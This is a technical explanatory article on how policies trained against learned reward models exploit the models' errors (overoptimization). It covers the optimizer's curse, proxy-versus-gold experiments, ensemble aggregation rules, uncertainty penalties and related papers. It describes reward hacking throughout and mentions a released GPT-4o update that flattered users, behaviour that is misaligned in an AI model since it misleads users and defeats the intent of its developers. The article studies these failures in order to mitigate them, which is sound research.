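# Ensembles and uncertainty penalties against exploitation of learned reward and value models

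## How maximizing a learned reward finds its errors

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties are methods for protecting a machine-learning system from mistakes in the score it is trained to maximize. Developers often want behaviour that no formula captures, such as a helpful answer or a smooth movement of a robot arm. So they train a separate model to score the system's behaviour, then train the system to get higher scores. Like any trained model, the scoring model makes errors, and a search for high scores tends to find behaviour that it scores too highly. An ensemble is a set of scoring models whose scores are compared. An uncertainty penalty lowers the score wherever it seems unreliable.

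The two main kinds of scoring model are reward models and value functions. A reward model scores an output by how good people, or a stand-in for them, would judge it. A value function estimates the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. For a state s, this is V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ, a number a little below 1, discounts the later ones. For example, a chess program's estimate of its chances of winning from a position is a value function. Value functions usually learn in part from their own estimates for later states, so their errors can compound. Reward models for language models don't have this complication, so they are the easier place to start.

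### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models for language models learn from pairs. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, links those choices to a score r:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts r to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. This hardly matters with a single reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in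 *Helping or Herding?* that it matters when several models score the same response, because the lowest or middle score is meaningless if each model has its own zero. They add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

The learned score is a proxy reward, and the quality it should measure is the true reward. Nobody can observe the true reward directly while the policy (the model whose outputs are scored) is being optimized.

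### Two ways to raise the score

Best-of-n draws n candidate responses from a fixed policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning updates the policy in many small steps that make high-scoring responses more likely.

Researchers usually measure how far either method has moved from the reference policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-n, papers commonly use the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows is an upper bound on the KL divergence rather than its exact value.

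In reinforcement learning the same quantity commonly serves as a brake. The policy π maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. If the policy could take any shape at all, the best solution would be π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). In words, each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

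### Why the winner is overrated

If a reward model scores n equally good candidates, each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring candidate is the one with the largest error. Its score is therefore too high on average, even though the model doesn't overrate candidates in general.

| Candidates (n) | Expected error of the winner | Upper bound on KL (nats) |
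|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) named the effect in decision analysis. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry reproduces their smallest example, in which choosing among three worthless options produces an expected disappointment of 0.85. Expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of candidates, n. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a ceiling of √(2 log n), so each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before. The growth never stops, though, and averaging the scores of several models slows it only to the extent that their errors are independent.

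When candidates differ in true quality, part of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is real. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with variances Var(X) and Var(Z). The real fraction of the lead is then Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), and the rest is error. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates appears to lead by about 3.55 points, of which 1.77 are quality and 1.77 are error. The share due to error grows as the candidates get closer in quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, found the same pattern in their corrected simulations, where disappointment shrank as the true values of the options moved apart.

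*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for loops in which a language-model system tests changes to itself and keeps those that measure well. It adds a special case in which a change does harm of size e and the measurement noise has standard deviation e. The loop accepts such a change only when the noise exceeds e. The measurements of accepted changes are therefore too high by 1.53e on average, so these changes look like improvements of about 0.5e even though each one does harm.

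That case requires candidates that are worse than what they replace. Best-of-n chooses among a policy's own responses. As long as errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, a response with a higher proxy reward always has a higher expected true reward, though the difference in true reward is smaller. Selecting overestimates therefore explains why the true reward is lower than the proxy predicts, but does not by itself explain why the true reward would ever fall.

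### Leaving the training data

True reward falls only if the reward model's errors grow as optimization proceeds. They grow because the reward model is accurate, if at all, on the kind of output its annotators compared, and optimization moves the policy toward other kinds. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the error dependent on the decision, because changing the responses changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. Length is a standard example. If the longer answer was better in every training pair, the reward model's score will probably rise with length, and keep rising for answers far longer than any an annotator saw. Such answers are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

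Good test results offer little protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies the problem outside language models, in work that fits a model to past decisions, uses it to find a better decision rule, and then uses a fitted model again to estimate the improvement. In the paper's simulated refugee-matching problem, no assignment of refugees to cities could beat a random one, but the standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%, similar to published estimates for the real problem.

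Bastani and colleagues constructed cases in which the usual defences failed even in combination. The model was accurate and well calibrated on held-out data, belonged to a family rich enough to contain the truth, and was trained on randomized data. One model was used to choose the rule and a separately trained model to evaluate it. The spurious gain could still be arbitrarily large. The cause in these cases was regularization, the standard practice of pulling a model's estimates toward a default where data are thin. The resulting bias is small on the historical data but can be large on the decisions the optimizer selects. Training a second model did not expose the bias because both models shared it.

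### The proxy and gold experiment

Measuring the fall in true reward is expensive when the true reward is human judgement, since every point on the curve needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

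The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, which is the pattern now called overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fit the gold reward:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The fitted constants a and b describe the early gain and the later damage, respectively. (The original calls them α and β, but that β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

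Larger proxies did better, mostly because b was smaller. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than roughly 2,000, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one. A larger policy (6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) gained less from the optimization and peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given proxy reward, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

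Gao and colleagues interpret a as reflecting the selection of noise and b as mostly reflecting failure outside the training distribution. This is a sensible interpretation of the curves, but they did not test it separately.

One sample prompt from Gao and colleagues is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Under a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 responses was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000 candidates the winner was a pothole, which the gold reward model scored above the sponge. The gold reward model is itself only a model, so the experiment measures the gap between two models. It doesn't measure the gap between labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues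 acknowledge this limitation, and warn that their curves may break down for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

The finding has held up well within those limits. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the pattern with openly available models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

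The newest version of this experiment, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to study how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In the paper's idealized model, the largest possible gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows as √min(log M, K). Once K passes about log M, further optimization can only exploit errors in the learned reward. The predicted dependence on M closely fitted the experiments, and it implies that extra labels allow little more safe optimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40%.

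Overoptimization has also affected a released product. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert recounts that OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model validated nearly anything users told it. A reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards in training. Offline benchmarks and trials with users had looked good.

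### What a KL penalty charges for

According to Lambert, the KL penalty is the main way to limit overoptimization in practice. It keeps the policy near the reference, where the reward model is less likely to be wrong. But the penalty depends only on how far a response's probability has moved, regardless of why it moved.

The ideal penalized policy boosts a high-scoring response whether the score reflects real quality or an error in the reward model. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, both score 3 points above an ordinary response, and β = 1. The penalized policy makes each of them e³, or about 20, times more likely relative to the ordinary one. If the first response earned its 3 points by being excellent and the second got them through a reward model error, both still receive the same boost and incur the same penalty. Raising β shrinks both boosts equally.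 Wang and colleagues similarly object that staying close to a reference also suppresses valuable improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the annotated responses often did not come from the reference policy, so staying close to it does not guarantee that the reward model will be accurate.

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with different values of β and found the same gold reward at any given KL. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as early stopping would. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. They also note that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL, so a low KL can be misleading.

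### Ignorance and noise

A better penalty would apply only where the score is likely to be wrong, which requires estimating where that is. The reward model's output does not provide this estimate. Suppose a thousand annotators compared two poems and split evenly. A well-trained reward model gives the poems equal scores. It may well also give equal scores to two responses in a language that never appeared in the preference data. The Bradley-Terry formula turns both ties into the same 50% preference probability.

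The even split over the poems is label noise and would remain even with another thousand annotators. The tie in the unfamiliar language reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and could be reduced with more data. Label noise is common in this field. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. But much of the noise's effect on the trained score averages out. When Aouad and colleagues drew their labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, a third of the labels flipped, and the gain still grew with the number of comparisons in nearly the same way.

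Epistemic uncertainty is the more dangerous of the two under optimization, because selecting for high scores favors responses the model is uncertain about. Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good responses. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 90 familiar responses and 2 on the 10 strange ones. On average, it will overrate the best-scoring familiar response by about 0.5 and the best-scoring strange one by about 3.1, and the highest-scoring response overall will nearly always be a strange one.

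The defence is to subtract something for the strangeness:

penalized score = r(x, y) − λ · u(x, y),

where u is the estimated epistemic uncertainty and λ the weight of the penalty. With u equal to the standard deviation of the error and λ = 1.54, the strange responses lose 3.1 points and the familiar ones 0.3, and the best of the strange group no longer has an advantage. A strange response can still win if its score is high enough to cover the deduction. Unlike the KL penalty, this charge leaves the policy free to move a long way from the reference, provided that the score there is well supported.

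In the example, u was known exactly. In a real system it must be estimated, and the penalty does not correct an overestimate that u doesn't reflect. The most common method is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same task, with different random starting points or training data, and use the spread of their scores on a response as the estimate of u.

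## Ways to combine the scores of an ensemble

### Making the members differ

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is informative only if they fit the preference data about equally well but extrapolate from it differently. Identical copies of a reward model would agree even on responses they all score incorrectly. Developers get members that extrapolate differently by varying the random seed that sets a network's initial weights, the order of the training data, or the data themselves.

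The classical method is to vary each member's training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained an ensemble of reward models on people's choices between video clips, one to two seconds long, of Atari games and simulated robots. Each member learned from its own sample of N comparisons, drawn at random with replacement from a dataset of N, so some comparisons appeared several times and others never. A given comparison appears in a sample with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, so when N is large, each member learns from about 63% of the comparisons in the dataset.

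Resampling the training data tends to make neural networks less accurate, and they mostly don't need it to differ from one another. A linear model has a single best fit, which training reaches from any starting point, so only different data can make two copies differ. A neural network has many solutions that fit about equally well, and its initial weights influence which one it reaches. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that ensembles of image classifiers were less accurate with resampled data than with different seeds alone. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) found that different seeds and shuffled data were also enough when ensembles were used to measure uncertainty, and that resampling made the results worse. Its default of five members is also the size that Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein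 and colleagues adopted for reward models.

A reward model for language usually starts from a pretrained language model, so changing the random seed changes less of the model. Coste and colleagues varied only the data order and the initial weights of the new final layer, which outputs the score. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also gave every comparison a random weight of 2 or 0 for each member, so that each member learned from about half the data. They trained all layers, but suspected that the common starting point still left the members too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. From these they built pretrain ensembles, whose members differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and finetune ensembles,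 whose members share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning.

Other methods also keep ensemble members from becoming too similar. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, penalizes each member for moving far from its own random starting weights, because training on the same data would otherwise make the members more alike. The system in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which arranges products, videos and livestreams for online shoppers, assigns training batches to its members in turn, so each member trains on a different part of the data stream.

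### Giving the scores a common zero

Preference training determines only the differences between a member's scores for responses to the same prompt. Each member's scores for a prompt therefore include an arbitrary constant, and they need a common zero before they can be compared with another member's. Suppose one member scores a pair of responses 5 and 3, and another scores them −1 and −3. Both predict that people will prefer the first response 88% of the time, even though their scores for each response are 6 points apart.

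Members of an ensemble may each add a different constant to all their scores for a prompt, and the damage depends on the rule that combines the scores. If one of five members scores every response to a prompt 10 points below the others, the minimum is always that member's score, and the other four have no effect. The median can likewise always be the score of the member with the middle constant. The constants don't change which response has the highest mean, because they shift the mean of every response to the prompt equally. They do distort measured disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that differing constants add to the spread even where the members agree about quality. The distortion can also vary between responses to the same prompt, since a member's error may add to its constant on one response and offset it on another.

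Christiano and colleagues rescaled each member's scores over a whole dataset before averaging them. This only partly corrects the offsets between members, because a member whose scores average zero overall can still be 2 points too high on one prompt and 2 points too low on another.

With the term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to pull each pair's sum toward zero, the quantity to minimize for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ becomes

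−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and η is a small weight. Each member in the example would move to scores of 1 and −1, which keeps the difference of 2 and removes the disagreement. (*Helping or Herding?* prints the extra term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, where it should have a minus sign.) *RewardUQ* uses the same term and warns that researchers often overlook it, which can make their standard deviations far too large.

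The resulting zero is relative, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones are both centred on it. This is enough for ranking responses to the same prompt. On prompts unlike the training data, the members must extrapolate the zero too, and their zeros may diverge again.

Some ensembles avoid the problem. Gleave and Irving measured disagreement between predicted preference probabilities, where the free constant cancels. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant.

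### Five rules and three responses

Suppose five members with a common zero score two responses to the same prompt:

- A: 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0
- B: 4, 4, 4, 4, −1

A third response, C, is worthless, but all five members score it 4 by mistake. In the table, μ is the mean of the five scores, σ² is their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and σ is the standard deviation.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
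|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Median | middle score | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 1.90 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | μ − λσ, with λ = 1 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Mean minus variance | μ − λσ², with λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Coste and colleagues call the minimum "worst-case optimization" and the variance rule "uncertainty-weighted optimization". The mean and the median select B over A, and the other three rules select A.

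Whether B is the better response depends on which ensemble members have misjudged it. If the fifth member has made a random mistake, B is excellent and the cautious rules wrongly reject it. If the other four have overrated B, the fifth member's score is the only sign of the error. The second case is more likely under optimization because optimization favours overrated responses.

Each rule protects against a different pattern of error. The mean only dilutes a mistake: if the policy finds a response that one of five members overrates by 10 points, the mean still rises by 2. The median of five can tolerate one or two badly wrong members, but not three. The minimum overrates a response only if every member does. However, a single member that underrates the response can make the minimum too low, and adding members tends to lower it further. With independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest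 of 5 scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of 10 is 1.54.

The choice under either penalty depends heavily on the weight λ. The variance rule switches from B to A when λ reaches about 0.25, where the penalty on B's variance of 4 cancels its one-point lead. The standard deviation rule switches at about 0.52, so subtracting half a standard deviation would leave B ahead by 2.00 to 1.97. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract a full standard deviation. *OneTrans-GSR* subtracts a hundredth of one, which would lower B's score from 3.00 to 2.98 and rarely change a decision.

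The weight for the variance rule also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubled, B's lead would double but its variance would quadruple, so the switch would happen at half the old λ. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores, so its weight is easier to reuse with another reward model.

Both penalties treat an unusually high score the same way as an unusually low one, because variance ignores the direction of a deviation. Suppose a response D has scores 2, 7, 2, 2, 2. No member scores D below A, and one scores it far higher. Yet D has the same mean and variance as B, so both penalties reduce it to 1.00, which is lower than any member's score, and select A. Some suspicion of the 7 is reasonable, since it may be the error that the policy is exploiting, but the median and the minimum already discount it and still give D a score of 2.

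All five rules fail on C. The median ties it with B, and the other four rank it first, with no deduction for disagreement because the members agree perfectly. A more complex formula wouldn't help, because an excellent response could receive the same five scores, and any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two alike. Such unanimous mistakes are common among reward models that share pretraining.

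### One formula behind three of the rules

Researchers first proposed the mean, minimum and variance rules as heuristics. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from a single formula.

They treat a response's score as a random quantity with a distribution p. For an ensemble, p can simply give each member's score a probability of 1/J. Then they imagine an adversary who replaces p with some other distribution Q in order to lower the expected score, and who has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The response's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

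r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

This mirrors the policy's own problem under a KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β), and the best adversary multiplies each score's old probability by exp(−r/β). Dividing by M = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the new probabilities add up to 1, so Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/M. It follows that log(Q/p) = −r/β − log M, and averaging this over Q gives KL(Q ‖ p) = −E_Q[r]/β − log M. When this goes back into the total, the two expected scores cancel and leave

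r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Economists and statisticians call this quantity the entropic risk measure. For B with β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the −1 from 20% to 97%, which lowers the expected score from 3 to −0.87. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.45 gives an effective reward of 0.58.

The three rules are special cases:

- **Large β gives the mean.** Here exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, so the logarithm is close to −μ/β and r̃ tends to μ. The adversary can't afford to change anything.
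- **Small β gives the minimum.** The lowest score dominates the average. If a single member gives that score, r̃ is approximately the lowest score plus β log J, and the second part vanishes as β shrinks.
- **A Gaussian distribution gives the variance rule.** In that case E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) exactly. This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

B's scores are nothing like a Gaussian, and the last two formulas come apart on them:

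| β | Exact formula for B | Gaussian form for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −17.00 |

At moderate β the Gaussian form penalizes B too little, because it ignores the fact that B's one outlier is low. The exact formula accounts for this, and it also gives D a sensible score, 2.22 at β = 1, which is above A's. Below β = 0.5 the Gaussian form penalizes B too much, and the result falls below −1, the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues object that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. The objection holds if the five scores are the only possible values. If they are a small sample from a wider distribution, the true reward could well be lower than the lowest of them, though −17 would still be hard to defend here.

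The standard deviation rule comes from a different adversary. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same entropic formula to disagreement among human raters and compares it with an adversary who can change the probabilities within a fixed budget ρ. The budget is measured by the χ² divergence, which adds up squared relative changes in probability. The worst expected score is then μ − √ρ · σ, provided that reaching it doesn't require a negative probability. *DARC* also derives a deduction proportional to σ from a statistical confidence bound. The median is not a case of either the entropic formula or the standard deviation rule.

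The pessimism of these methods is an assumption, justified only by the aim of guarding against exploitation of the reward model's errors. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version with no adversary, which averages over the possible rewards. It gives an effective reward of +β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean, so uncertainty raises a response's effective reward. For B with β = 1, it is 3.78.

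The proposed value of λ is also somewhat doubtful. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, which would spare developers from tuning λ, but they note that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. In practice they can differ widely. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a variance weight of 0.1. Setting β to 0.01 as well would have raised the variance weight to 50 and lowered B's score to −197.

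### Estimating a variance from five scores

Even with the right λ, a penalty is only as accurate as its estimate of the variance. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from J members is √(2/(J − 1)). This is about 71% for five members and 47% for ten, and reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. The standard deviation is easier to estimate, with a relative standard error of about 34% for five members.

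How the variance is computed can matter for an ensemble of this size. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared distances by J, as in the table above, while Hahami and colleagues divide by J − 1. Dividing by J − 1 raises B's variance from 4 to 5, so the variance rule switches its choice at a λ of about 0.20 instead of about 0.25. It also reverses the ranking when the penalty is half a standard deviation, with A scoring 1.96 and B 1.88.

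Optimization can exploit this imprecision. Suppose 100 strange responses all have the same large true variance. For about two of them, the five scores will by chance be so close together that the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance. Those two receive almost no penalty, and if their mean scores are also too high, a search for the best penalized score will tend to find them. Searching more candidates turns up more such responses.

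The exact entropic formula has the same difficulty. With few members, its estimate is too high on average because a small sample often misses the worst possibilities, and at small β a single low score determines the result. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the Gaussian form as the default for small ensembles. It needs only a mean and a variance, and the rest of the distribution's shape is even harder to estimate from five scores.

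## Tests of ensemble penalties in training language models

### Five reward models against one

A variance estimated from five scores is rough, but penalties based on it did well in the first systematic test on language models. Coste and colleagues repeated the proxy and gold experiment of Gao and colleagues, using ensembles instead of single proxies. The policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better response in each pair. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped a random 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and formed ensembles of five proxies that differed only in their random seeds.

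Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all ended with a higher gold reward than the average result of using each of the five ensemble members alone. The gain was up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. With label noise, the mean overoptimized but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. The runs without label noise are a weak test of protection against overoptimization, because Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce any in that setting.

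Percentages are hard to interpret for scores without a natural zero. Coste and colleagues also counted how often an ensemble's final response got a higher gold score than a single proxy's. The table shows some of these win rates with 25% label noise. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Proxy size and method | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
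| 44 million, best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the benefit came from averaging five models, and the penalty added less than 4 points. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the mean's gold reward was already falling by the end, so a longer search would probably have increased the penalty's advantage. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added 7 or 8 points.

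The reinforcement learning runs lasted 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A KL penalty alone needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it lost a good deal of gold reward. The ensemble with the small KL penalty stayed stable when the researchers extended training to 10,000 steps, and it also worked with 35% label noise. For their main comparison, they chose each method's KL coefficient by its final gold reward, which a developer without a gold reward model can't do.

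The ensemble's disagreement changed during training much as the theory predicts. When the policy maximized the mean score under label noise, the variance among the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, but it grew by only about 20% under the variance penalty. Ensembles of four did nearly as well as ensembles of five, ensembles of three did noticeably worse, and most reasonable penalty weights worked.

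Picking one good reward model in advance would have been difficult. In the noiseless best-of-n runs, the member with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while some members with lower losses did.

In sample answers to a question about the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single proxy wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called Seattle-Tacoma a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a shorter and more orderly answer, but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A small reward model probably can't check a distance, and adding four similar models would not help.

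### Ensembles of adapters

Training five whole reward models takes a lot of compute. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, instead trained five low-rank adapters on one shared model. An adapter keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, so that an input z produces Wz + BAz. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is far smaller than the layer's width. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, they trained only 1.25% of the parameters across the whole ensemble.

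The drawback is that adapters on the same model tend to behave alike. Zhai and colleagues found that disagreement within a plain adapter ensemble rose steeply over the first 50 nats of optimization, but after that did little to distinguish good responses from those of an overoptimized policy.

An extra term in training forced the adapters apart. It stacks the A matrices of all five members into one tall matrix. If the members are identical, the rank of this matrix (the number of independent directions among its rows) equals that of a single member. If they are all different, the rank can be up to five times as high. Because rank is hard to optimize directly, the term rewards a large nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) relative to the overall size of the matrix's entries. For example, if each A matrix is a single row of length 1, this ratio is 1 when the rows are identical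 and √5, or about 2.24, when they are all at right angles. With this term, disagreement among the members rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

However, two adapters with different A matrices can respond to different features of a text and still give it the same wrong score. The main part of the training loss also depends only on the average of the members' scores, so nothing requires each member to fit the preferences by itself. Some of the spread between their scores may therefore be arbitrary.

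Zhai and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 350-million-parameter reward model. Even with the diversity term, a policy that maximized the ensemble's mean overoptimized significantly. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation eliminated the overoptimization over the length of the runs and gave a higher gold reward but a lower proxy score. They suggest that the penalty discourages the policy from exploring unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad. A working penalty should lower the proxy score anyway, because some of an unpenalized policy's score comes from errors in the reward model.

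This comparison of the mean and the penalty changed only the penalty and used four random seeds. The second experiment, with 7-billion-parameter models answering questions, is harder to interpret. The penalized adapter ensemble beat ordinary training by a wide margin, but ordinary training used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model. Part of the advantage may come from a better reward model, since the adapter ensemble predicted 72.0% of held-out preferences correctly and the single model 68.5%.

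### Ten heads on one model

An ensemble can use even less compute by varying only the final layer, or head. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used ten heads on a model from Google's Gemma family with about 2 billion parameters. They first trained the whole model with one head, then froze everything below the final layer, added nine more heads and trained all ten on the same preference data.

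The ten heads gave the same responses widely different scores. On four sets of benchmark responses, the variance of the ten scores for each response averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Constant offsets between the heads explain only part of this, because the heads also differed in the score gap they gave between the preferred and rejected responses in a pair.

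The disagreement may not measure a lack of preference data. With the layers below frozen, each head is a linear model, so fully trained heads would have been nearly identical. The researchers stopped after half a pass over the data, at a learning rate that could move each weight by roughly 0.02 at most. Such weights usually start at random values of about that size, so much of the disagreement may be left over from initialization.

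Banerjee and colleagues use the variance differently from the penalties described so far. They leave the score alone and multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its score, so the policy maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The best policy then multiplies a response's old probability by exp((r − μ)/σ² − 1), where μ is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The paper's formula omits μ, which is correct only if every response has the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above μ becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely if its variance is 1, but its probability doesn't change if its variance is 4.

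The researchers trained 80 policies with this variance-aware objective and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty, all starting from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They scored the results with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The average reward was 0.34 with the variance-aware objective and 0.31 without it, a difference well within chance. But the variance-aware objective reduced the variance across runs from 0.076 to 0.012 and the estimated risk of scoring below the starting policy from 29% to 5%.

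A stronger KL penalty may explain part of this. In the objectives as printed, the ordinary policy has a KL coefficient of 1, while the variance-aware policy has a coefficient of σ², which averaged more than 4 on the benchmark responses. A policy that stays closer to its starting point will vary less from run to run. Comparing the variance-aware policy with an ordinary policy under an equally strong KL penalty would show whether accounting for variance has an effect beyond that of the stronger penalty.

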